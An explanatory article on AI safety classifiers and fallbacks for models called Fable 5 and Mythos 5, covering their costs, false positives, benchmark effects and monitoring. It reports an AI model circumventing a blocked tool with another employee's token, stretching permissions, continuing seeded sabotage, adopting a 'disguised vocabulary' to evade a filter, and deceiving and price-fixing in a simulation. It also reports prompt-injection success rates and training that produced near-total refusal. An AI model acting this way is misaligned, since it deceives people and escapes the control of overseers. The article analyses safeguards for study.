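| Unlearning | The weights, after the main training | As little as a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or a jailbreak |
| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, plus suitable data |

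Most users of Fable 5 reach it only through Anthropic's service and can't fine-tune it, so they have to get past the classifiers to use the withheld ability. If the model had never learned the subject, getting past the classifiers wouldn't give them that ability unless they could supply the missing knowledge in their prompts.

### Is withholding enough?

Anthropic in effect replies that users can only reach the model through its classifiers. It wrote in June that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, while Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. If the classifiers catch every dangerous request before the model does any damage, an attacker who uses Fable 5 is no better off than if the model lacked the ability.

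In August, however, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The June statement was about a different field, and it also used "Fable 5" to mean the model with its classifiers, whereas the August statement was about what the model could do without them. Both statements can be true, but only the June one depends on the classifiers working.

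The case for withholding knowledge with classifiers, rather than removing it from the weights, is strongest where the same knowledge serves both attack and defence. A company that wants to repair a flaw often needs to know whether an attacker could exploit it. In biology, Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. If a developer removed this knowledge from the weights, defenders and vaccine researchers would lose it too. With classifiers, Anthropic can lift the restriction for some users and keep it for others.

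Classifiers are also easier to correct than training data filters. Anthropic narrowed its biology restrictions within about two months of launch by retraining only the classifier. If it had filtered too much biology out of the training data, it would have had to train the model on the missing material.

Filtering training data may also fail to remove an ability that doesn't depend on one body of facts. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained its Mythos-class models to predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but they did it better than specialised protein models. The ability presumably came from general biological knowledge and reasoning. A developer could hardly filter out all the data behind it without making the model worse at ordinary science.

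Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that could combine some of the advantages of both approaches. During training, these methods confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small part of the weights, which the developer can remove before release. The developer can then give the complete model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. Classifiers create a similar division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. With separate weights, a stolen copy of the public model would lack the dangerous part, though the developer would still have to protect the complete model. Published tests of how the method scales have used language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

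## Do classifiers change how the model is disposed to behave?

A classifier that only reads text and blocks some of it doesn't change how the main model tends to behave. The model's weights and its context (all the text it receives) determine how likely it is to give each possible answer, and the classifier changes neither.

Suppose a user lists some cold remedies and asks only which is cheapest, and the model would leave out the overdose risk in 30 of 100 answers. If an output check blocks 24 of those 30, users receive 76 answers, and 6 of them, or about 8%, leave out the risk. The check reduces how often users receive an answer that omits the risk, but the model still produces one 30% of the time.

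The argument holds only while the weights and context stay the same, and some safeguards deliberately change the model. Anthropic's first safeguard against using Fable 5 to build frontier language models modified the model's capabilities while it ran and silently lowered the quality of answers. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress, but that the launched version did not increase that distress. Ordinary classifiers don't modify the model directly, but they can affect its context or weights indirectly.

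### When a block enters the conversation

If the software leaves a refusal notice or another model's answer in the conversation, the main model's next answer depends partly on text it didn't write.

Text inserted into a model's conversation history can have a large effect on what the model does next. In tests that Anthropic reports, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Mythos 5 a history in which it seemed to have already started sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. Without such a history, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. A fallback answer from Opus 4.8 is much milder than a record of sabotage and might make the main model more cautious, but it would also influence the model by being in its history.

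A refusal can affect later answers. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page publishes the standing instructions for its apps. Under the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, once the model refuses a request for child-safety reasons, it must treat all later requests in that conversation with extreme caution. The instruction covers the model's own refusals, but if software had put a refusal notice in one of the model's earlier turns, the model might take it for its own refusal, and one mistaken flag could then affect the rest of the conversation.

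Developers can avoid this by editing the conversation history. When a classifier stops a streamed answer, Anthropic requires them to remove or update the refused turn before continuing. The API marks a classifier's refusals, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so developers can tell them apart. After the developer removes the turn, the model continues as if the user had never made the request.

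A classifier can also change the input the model responds to. According to the same prompt, Anthropic may send Opus 4.7 reminders, such as "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", when a user's message triggers a classifier. Users can fake these reminders, so the prompt also states that genuine ones will never loosen the model's restrictions.

For an agent, a block is also an obstacle to finishing the task. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5, Anthropic found cases in which a classifier blocked a command as unauthorised and the model then reasoned that its instructions had allowed it. In one case, the model argued that a request to publish a web page also covered overwriting a separate file. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the model's completions. The block probably exposed an existing tendency to stretch permissions rather than creating one.

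### When the model expects a filter

A model can also behave differently because it believes a filter is monitoring it, even if none exists. Anthropic saw this when several Mythos 5 agents, working on mathematics problems, accidentally shared a workspace and began shutting down each other's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed only one such episode, but it shows that expecting a filter can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

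The expectation could also make a model behave better, which would be a problem if the good behaviour stopped whenever the model thought nobody was checking. In a related experiment, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested in Mythos 5 and saw no dramatic change in behaviour. That is some reassurance about the situations it tested, but a model could respond differently to a filter than to a test.

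A classifier can't change how a model is disposed to behave if the model has no information about it. In Anthropic's apps, however, the system prompt that Opus 4.7 receives at the start of every conversation includes information about the company's classifiers.

### When verdicts become a training signal

A developer can use a classifier's verdicts to train the main model, which changes the model's weights. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team used its 4-billion-parameter guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes several answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

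The team began with harmful prompts, some of them jailbreak attempts, and had Qwen3-4B answer each one eight times. It dropped prompts whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, because equal rewards would have given the model nothing to learn from. This left about 20,000 training examples.

In the simpler version, an answer earned 1 if the guard judged both the reasoning and the final text safe, and 0 otherwise. The model learned to refuse almost everything. The team then added a second model that gave each answer a helpfulness score *h*, and changed the reward to:

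- the lower of −10 and *h*, if the guard judged the reasoning or the answer unsafe;
- the lower of −5 and *h*, if the answer was a refusal;
- *h*, in all other cases.

For example, with a helpfulness score of 2, a safe answer would earn 2, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10. Refusing now scored better than an unsafe answer but worse than a safe and useful one.

To measure the results, the team used two other judges, WildGuard and a large Qwen model, because Qwen3-4B might have learned to exploit weaknesses in the guard that trained it. These are the results when the model answered without writing out its reasoning first:

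| Reward used in training | Safe answers, judged by the large Qwen model | Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard's verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard's verdict and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The two judges gave different estimates of how much risk remained after training with the combined reward. WildGuard rated about 2% of answers unsafe, while the large Qwen model rated 13.5% unsafe. The training may also have made the model somewhat less capable. When it wrote out its reasoning, its score on expert-level science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

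The retrained Qwen3-4B still gives safer answers when it runs without a guard, so in this case the guard's verdicts have changed the model's disposition. But the training only rewards what the guard and the helpfulness model can recognise, so it doesn't directly discourage any kind of deception that both fail to detect.

Anthropic similarly says that when its evaluation and detection processes flag harmful outputs, its safeguards team can work with the fine-tuning teams to update the reward models, which score answers during training. The outputs that classifiers catch in one model could therefore influence how the next model behaves. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, however, Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on the traffic it keeps for safety purposes.

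### How Anthropic tested Fable 5

Anthropic's main alignment assessment tests for behaviour such as deception, sabotage and willing cooperation with misuse. Anthropic mostly ran it on Mythos 5 without the external safeguards, and writes that changes in behaviour caused by those safeguards "are not our focus here". In its launch post, Anthropic infers that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar", since the underlying model is the same.

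A large part of the assessment is an automated audit. An investigator model ran about 2,900 sessions with each model tested, based on about 1,450 scenarios. It could play the user, write the system prompt, invent tool results, insert false earlier turns and rewind the conversation. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen measures. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because many of the scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour.

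It is reasonable to infer Fable 5's behaviour from tests of Mythos 5, because a block or a fallback answer affects only some conversations. But any weakness in those tests also affects the conclusions about Fable 5. If Mythos 5 recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the results will make Fable 5 look better behaved than it is too. When UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to tell real records of its use from synthetic copies, it chose correctly in 84% of pairs, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8.

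Anthropic also ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on. It put Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 behind the misuse classifiers that it was using in early June, and let Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 as it does for the public. The two audits differed in several ways:

| | Main audit | Safeguards-on audit |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic tested | The bare model | The model with its classifiers and, for Fable 5, its fallback |
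| Investigations per model | About 2,900 | About 440 |
| Scenarios | Misuse, the model's own misbehaviour, ordinary use and open-ended exploration | Attempts at misuse only |
| Investigator | Mythos 5 and a helpful-only Opus 4.8 | A helpful-only Opus 4.8, limited to 50 actions |
| What the judge measured | Several dozen kinds of behaviour | Misuse only |

Fable 5 was generally less susceptible to misuse than the other two. The classifiers and the fallback probably explain much of this, because Mythos 5 without them had been about as susceptible as Opus 4.8. The smaller audit didn't measure whether Fable 5 deceives its users or uses tools recklessly.

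In more than half of the conversation transcripts, requests to Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 therefore wrote many of the answers that counted towards Fable 5's score. This doesn't matter for measuring how safe the product is, but a researcher studying Fable 5's own dispositions has to separate the two models' answers. UK AISI's testing software records which model wrote each answer, according to its guide *Fallbacks*. The same problem can affect tests of the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for which Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks.

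### Misbehaviour on other subjects

Fable 5's new classifiers screen for particular subjects and uses, such as hacking and biology, so they can miss a model lying or acting recklessly while it works on something else.

In one example from Anthropic's audit of the bare Mythos 5, the investigator asked the model, acting as a coding agent, to create a pull request, which proposes changes to a shared codebase. The usual tool was blocked "due to security concerns". The model searched the system's stored secrets and found another employee's access token. It used the token even though it had noted in its reasoning that doing so was "ethically questionable" and that the pull request would appear under the other person's name.

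No external classifiers were running, so the example doesn't prove that Fable 5's classifiers would have missed this. A cyber classifier might react to a search through stored secrets. But the user had made a routine request, and the commands for creating a pull request look the same whoever owns the token. To detect the problem, a classifier would have to track who had given the model permission to do what.

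More direct evidence comes from Andon Labs, which had Fable 5 manage a simulated vending-machine business with its safeguards on. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices. In a version with several competing AI models, it was the only model to start a price-fixing arrangement, even though it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" in its reasoning. The classifiers never triggered a fallback during these tests, so they didn't block any of this behavior. Fable 5 also noted that its customers weren't real, so it might behave differently with real ones.

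Mythos 5 can also use tools carelessly. Anthropic took coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database, and restarted them just before the destructive action. Mythos 5 behaved destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to affect the work of more people, though they were rare even in this test.

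A company can build classifiers to detect types of conduct rather than subjects. OpenAI's monitors for Astra, for example, check for unauthorised actions, and Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's traffic found some of the incidents above. Such a monitor would be more likely to catch the borrowed token than one built to detect dangerous biology.

### Why clean transcripts can mislead

Suppose a good model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations and a bad one in 1%. To find out which kind a model is, a reviewer reads 1,000 of its conversations and finds no misbehaviour.

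If conversations are independent and the model misbehaves in each with probability *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean conversations is (1 − *p*)^1000. That is about 37% for the good model (0.999^1000) and about 0.004% for the bad one (0.99^1000), so the good model is about 8,500 times as likely to produce 1,000 clean transcripts.

Now suppose a filter hides 95% of the misbehaviour and the reviewer sees only what reached the users. The visible rates fall to 0.005% and 0.05%:

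| | Chance of 1,000 clean transcripts from the good model | Chance from the bad model | Odds in favour of the good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36.8% | 0.0043% | About 8,500 to 1 |
| Filter hides 95% of misbehaviour | 95.1% | 60.6% | About 1.6 to 1 |

If the reviewer initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely, the clean transcripts would leave about a 0.01% chance that the model is bad without the filter, but about a 39% chance with it. With the filter, the reviewer would need about 20,000 clean conversations to get back to odds of 8,500 to 1.

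A reviewer who can also see the log of blocked messages can tell the two models apart much more reliably. In 1,000 conversations, the filter would block about one case of misbehaviour by the good model and between nine and ten by the bad one. If neither the log nor the transcripts contain any misbehaviour, the odds return to 8,500 to 1 in favour of the good model. If the log contains nine genuine cases and nothing got past the filter, the evidence favours the bad model by more than 100,000 to 1.

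Real logs also contain false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, the reviewer should expect about 21 entries for the good model and 29 for the bad one. Counting entries then gives weak evidence, since a log of 21 would favour the good model by only about 4 to 1. The reviewer can recover most of the lost evidence by reading each entry and separating real cases from false alarms.

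A log is less useful for judging the model's behaviour if the filter stopped the request before the model could answer, because the entry shows the request but not how the model would have responded. In Anthropic's example for developers of a blocked request, the answer is empty and the model has produced no output tokens. Anthropic can investigate further using the traffic it keeps, but outside reviewers usually have only the transcripts they can collect themselves.

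The filter hides only the behaviour it detects. If it looks for hacking and the model lies about its work, the lies remain in the transcripts, and a reviewer able to recognise them can still find them. The absence of hacking help in filtered transcripts is not evidence that the model is trustworthy in general.

### Judging the system instead of the model

The behaviour of the whole system, including any filter, helps or harms users. In the example above, the bad model with a filter would expose users to about one case of misbehaviour in 2,000 conversations, while the good model without a filter would expose them to two. Users are safer with the filtered bad model as long as the filter stays on and keeps catching 95% of the misbehaviour, so a company has good reason to judge the whole system before it releases a product.

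Anthropic found a large difference of this kind when it tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent that reads it. It tested its models as browser agents in 129 environments, with up to ten attacks in each. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. The safeguards may include more than classifiers.

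| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in use at the time | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Of the three models, Opus 4.8 was the most vulnerable without safeguards and the least vulnerable with the safeguards in use at the time. The results with safeguards matter more to someone choosing a browser assistant. But a developer who plans to run one of these models with different safeguards, or none, needs the results without them, because the results with safeguards would make Opus 4.8 look like the safest choice.

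## What do classifiers cost in computing, delay and blocked harmless requests?

An operator has to run the classifier on every message, because nobody knows in advance which few are harmful. The computing costs money, the check can keep users waiting, and the classifier will block some harmless requests. A smaller classifier is cheaper and faster to run but may make more mistakes.

### Computing

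Suppose that running a large external classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit. In a cascade, a first stage that costs *c* checks every exchange and passes a share *e* of them to the large classifier. The average cost per exchange is then

*C* = *c* + *e* × 1

In the two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic:

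*C* = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the cascade's total of 0.43, which is the reported 77%. If the first stage had escalated nothing, the total would still have been 0.33, so a stricter threshold would save less than a quarter.

An activation probe almost removes the first term, because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. With *c* close to 0 and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055, roughly one eighth of 0.43. This matches the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues measured.

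They compare all four of their systems on computing cost, with the oldest set to 100, and on the share of live queries that each system refuses:

| System | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

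The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of the reduction. A newer classifier model and more efficient software cut computation to a third before the team added a first stage. The cascade then reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. The formula gives 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.43), so the formula is only an approximation. The probe reduced computation by the remaining factor of eight.

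Operators usually state the extra computing as a percentage of what the main model uses. According to Anthropic, the first constitutional classifiers added 23.7%, and the new system adds about 1%. The table is consistent with this, since if 100 units correspond to 23.7%, then 3.5 units correspond to 0.8%. This is a rough check, because the oldest system in the table is a later version of the original design.

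The 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4. An external classifier takes about the same computation to run whichever model wrote the text, so if the main model needed a fifth as much computation, the same classifiers would add about 5%. A developer who puts a guard with 8 billion parameters behind a chat model with 4 billion could use more computation to check answers than to write them.

The escalated share also depends on who uses the system. The 5.5% comes from general traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. If the probe escalated 40% of messages from a drug company's staff, classification would take about seven times as much computing per exchange. This concern is realistic because the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers do.

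Tests can overstate how much computation a probe saves in production. On a collection of earlier jailbreak attempts, a probe combined with the larger external classifier outperformed that classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, which implies that only about 1% of exchanges needed the second check. In production, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, which reduces the saving to about 18-fold. The operator probably chose a lower threshold in production to avoid missing unfamiliar attacks.

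A developer who runs a guard model pays for graphics processors instead. Zaratiana and colleagues measured how many texts per second one A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, could check in batches of 16. It checked 19 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 253 with their own much smaller GLiGuard. At full load all day, one processor could check about 1.6 million texts with Qwen3Guard or 22 million with GLiGuard. An app that checks both prompts and answers needs two checks per exchange, plus spare capacity for busy hours.

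GLiGuard is fast, but it does worse than WildGuard on harmless texts that look dangerous. On answers from XSTest, which tests whether classifiers wrongly flag such texts, GLiGuard had an F1 of 74.3 and WildGuard had 94.7, although their averages across four tests of answers were nearly the same. Zaratiana and colleagues found that one part of GLiGuard sometimes reacts to surface features of the text, and they list its sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem for future work. A developer who chooses GLiGuard to save on processors may get more complaints from users.

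### Delay

Most of the delay that users notice comes from how the operator delivers the answer, not from the classifier's own speed. Suppose the main model needs half a second to start and then writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second, and a check takes 0.3 seconds. The operator has several options:

| Method | First words appear after | What the user can read before a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole answer until the check is done | 10.8 seconds | Nothing |
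| Check and release the answer in blocks of 50 tokens | 1.8 seconds | The blocks that passed |
| Show each token at once and check alongside | 0.5 seconds | Everything up to the flag, including about 15 tokens written during the check |

The first method delays the complete answer by only 0.3 seconds, but the user looks at an empty screen for 10.8 seconds instead of half a second. A classifier ten times as fast would only reduce this wait to about 10.5 seconds. Releasing the answer in blocks removes most of the wait, and a faster classifier then makes a visible difference.

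A prompt check doesn't have to add delay. In this example, if the check runs while the main model is starting, it finishes before the first token is ready. However, the operator then pays for some generation on requests that the check blocks.

Researchers have timed several guards in two setups. Liu and colleagues ran texts in batches of eight but did not name the processor. Zaratiana and colleagues ran texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens on an A100 GPU.

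| Guard | Reported time per text | Tokens it writes | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 29 ms | 3 | Batches of eight, processor not named |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 62 ms | 3 | Same |
| REALGUARD (8B) | 57 ms | 15 | Same |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 64 ms | 12 | Same |
| WildGuard (7B) | 74 ms | 21 | Same |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 425 ms | 279 | Same |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 792 ms | 285 | Same |
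| GLiGuard (0.3B) | 26–73 ms | None | One A100 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 85–314 ms | 1 | One A100 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 423–486 ms | Short verdict | One A100 |

A guard's speed often depends more on how many tokens it generates than on its size. WildGuard is smaller than Llama Guard 4 but slower, because it generates 21 tokens instead of 3. ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard but is faster, because it gives a one-word verdict.

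Unlike GuardReasoner, some guards give their verdict before explaining it. Liu and colleagues timed one such guard, ThinkGuard, at 38 ms for the verdict and another 1,453 ms for the explanation. The operator can act on the verdict immediately and request the explanation only when somebody wants to review the decision. However, an explanation written after the verdict can't improve it.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard takes 64 ms in one setup and more than 420 ms in the other, probably because Liu and colleagues divided the time for a batch by the eight texts in it. Eight times 64 ms is about half a second, close to the other measurement. Zaratiana and colleagues also found that the A100 checked 14 texts a second in batches of eight, which is 71 ms per text, similar to the 64 ms figure.

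If this explanation is right, a user whose message is in the batch waits about half a second for Qwen3Guard, about a quarter of a second for Llama Guard 3 and about six seconds for the larger GuardReasoner. The times in the upper part of the table would then help in planning how many processors to buy, but they would understate how long a user waits.

Better software might shorten some of these times. On the A100, a Qwen3Guard model with half as many parameters was no faster than the larger one, and it checked no more texts per second in larger batches. This suggests that the test setup limited its speed.

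A probe adds almost no delay, because its score is available nearly as soon as the main model has processed a token. Only the escalated exchanges, about one in 18 in Anthropic's production test, need a second classifier.

Checking an answer repeatedly as it grows takes more computation for some guards than for others. GLiGuard's internal state for each word depends on the words after it as well as those before, so it must reprocess the whole text whenever the answer gets longer. If it checked a 500-token answer every 50 tokens, it would process 2,750 tokens, 5.5 times as many as in a single check at the end. A guard that processes text from left to right can keep its earlier computations and process each token only once.

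A late block also wastes the time the user has already spent. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, a test by the biology software company LatchBio, looked at refusals by Claude Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5. In most of the company's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model so that users don't lose this work.

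### What a flag rate counts

Anthropic's post about its newer classifiers reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, and the 0.38% also measures refusals on production traffic. Both figures can therefore include harmful queries that the classifiers were right to stop, so neither is a false positive rate.

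An invented example shows how the two rates relate. Suppose that 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a classifier flags 500 exchanges, including 9 of the harmful ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 491 | 999,499 | 999,990 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 500 of a million exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05%. It flags 491 of the 999,990 harmless exchanges, a false positive rate of 0.049%, or fewer than one in 2,000. It also catches 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges, a recall of 90%. But its precision is only 1.8%, so about 98 of every 100 exchanges it blocks are harmless.

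When harm is this rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate. Even if all 500 flags were mistakes, the false positive rate would be about 0.05%. Anthropic's wording is therefore unlikely to understate how often its classifiers block harmless queries. But the share of flags that are mistakes can't be calculated from the flag rate alone. If 400 of the 500 flagged exchanges were harmful, the flag rate would be the same, but precision would be 80% and the false positive rate about 0.01%.

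A flag rate can also change while the classifier's accuracy stays the same. If attackers added 1,000 harmful messages to the million and the classifier caught 900 of them, the flag rate would rise to 0.14% even though the classifier flagged no more harmless messages than before.

The 87% improvement also depends on the starting point, which is the 0.38% figure for the original classifiers from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also give a comparison that is closer to like for like, between the final system and their own version of the old design. Their version of the old design refused 0.073% of production queries and the final system refused 0.050%, a drop of about a third.

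The two-stage cascade refused 0.036% of queries, and the final system's switch to a probe added about 140 refusals per million. The switch also cut computing by 87%, and paid attackers found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt. An operator could reasonably accept that trade, though the researchers who received the extra refusals might disagree.

Anthropic obtained the 0.05% figure from a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. People often rephrase and retry a blocked request, and each attempt can trigger another flag. If nobody saw a block during the test, the figure doesn't include these retries.

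### How often Fable 5 hands over a request

Fable 5's classifiers trigger far more often than the CBRN system because they cover broader subjects. At launch, Anthropic described the safeguards as deliberately cautious and stricter than ideal, and warned that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. It said that fewer than 5% of sessions would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

Scientists soon complained. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards just by using standard cancer terminology. Several observers suspected that the system also considered earlier conversations and the user's profile, but Anthropic did not publish full technical details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it did. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions a user who joked that the model "still refuses to answer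 how babies are made" and others whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

Independent testers found rates above 5%, because their tests contain more science than ordinary traffic does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents. It also reports that Vals AI, another testing company, found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

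These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because a biologist may get a fallback on almost every request to Fable 5 while someone who uses it to write letters may never see one. None of the figures is a false positive rate, since nobody counted how many of the flagged requests were harmless. But answering biology exam questions gives little help to someone trying to make a weapon, so most of the refusals in these tests were probably unnecessary.

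It is also debatable which of these refusals are classifier errors. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. If a student asks how cells divide and the system hands the question to a weaker model, the classifier may have followed its rules correctly, even though the question is harmless. A company that measures false positives against its own policy would not count such blocks as errors.

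Anthropic defends the broad classifier by arguing that waiting for better safeguards would have been worse for users. It estimates that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. With the broad classifier, people could use Fable 5 for everything except biology while the company worked on a narrower one. This is a good argument for users who write software, but a biologist would have benefited little from the early release.

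### What blocking does to benchmark scores

The effect of a mistaken flag depends on what the system does next. Vals AI tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, an expert-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second among all models, but its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th when refusals counted as failures.

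The 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions and answered at most 62.4% itself. Since it got 55.56% of the whole test right, it was correct on at least 89% of the questions it answered.

Neither published score measures what Fable 5 itself can do in science. The higher one includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong answers. The 89% is not a fair estimate either, because it covers only the questions the classifiers let through, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

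Both scores are still useful to a customer. The higher one describes what a scientist would get in Anthropic's apps, where the fallback is automatic, and the lower one what a developer would get through the API without setting up a fallback. The choice between them hardly matters for most other work, since counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the fallback mainly affected four tests, including GPQA and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures command-line work.

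On Agents' Last Exam, the fallback preserved less of Fable 5's performance. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 alone. The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% may partly reflect the tasks, because the classifiers diverted scientific ones.

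These effects make testing more laborious. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, recorded a switch of models in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Requests rerouted to another model also still count towards the bill, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* points out.

Some testers would not submit their questions because Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because it wanted to keep its private questions secret. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can now use the newer model without data retention until the company introduces a system that stores the data under the customer's control.

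### The August 2026 change

The narrower biology classifier that Anthropic introduced on 7 August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Hospital staff who had been getting 100 such fallbacks a week would now get about 15, if their questions were typical.

Anthropic explains the change by sorting requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes), very probably harmless, and clearly harmless. The classifier deliberately blocks the first two groups. It also blocks part of the third as a safety margin, in case someone has disguised a dangerous request as an ordinary one. This margin was very wide at launch, and the August version narrowed it.

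When Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, it described harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, it gave up to reduce the fallbacks.

The change helps patients, students and clinicians more than researchers. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and offers vetted users separate access. Toxicology matters to medicine, and Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom.

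In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives with the newest safeguards for Fable 5.1. Part of this improvement comes from a policy change, as the company now allows people to use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Because requests that used to trigger the classifier are now permitted, the number of blocks can fall even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

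Independent tests in September still found frequent refusals. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the system fell back to an older model on 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. It scored 85.02% with fallbacks allowed and 79.03% when tasks that used them were counted as failures. The difference implies that about 16 of the 23 tasks succeeded with the older model's help and the other 7 failed anyway.

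When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. It reported 8% for Fable 5, but that was a share of tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A long task with one short fallback adds more to the share of tasks than to the share of tokens. LatchBio, which tests biology in more depth, found that Fable 5.1 still refused many biological requests, including harmless ones.

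### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Unlike a fallback, the first version of Fable 5's safeguard against AI development was not visible. It applied to work such as building systems for large-scale training, designing chips for machine learning and setting up the initial training of new language models.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's original description of the safeguard on his blog. The safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective instead of switching to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, using steering vectors (lists of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was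 the first time the company had announced such silent interventions.

Anthropic therefore told the public that the safeguard existed, but did not tell users when it affected their own requests. This matters most for people the classifier flags by mistake. They can respond to a visible refusal by rephrasing the question, using another model or complaining, but if they unknowingly receive a worse answer, they may blame their own prompt, or trust the answer and build on it.

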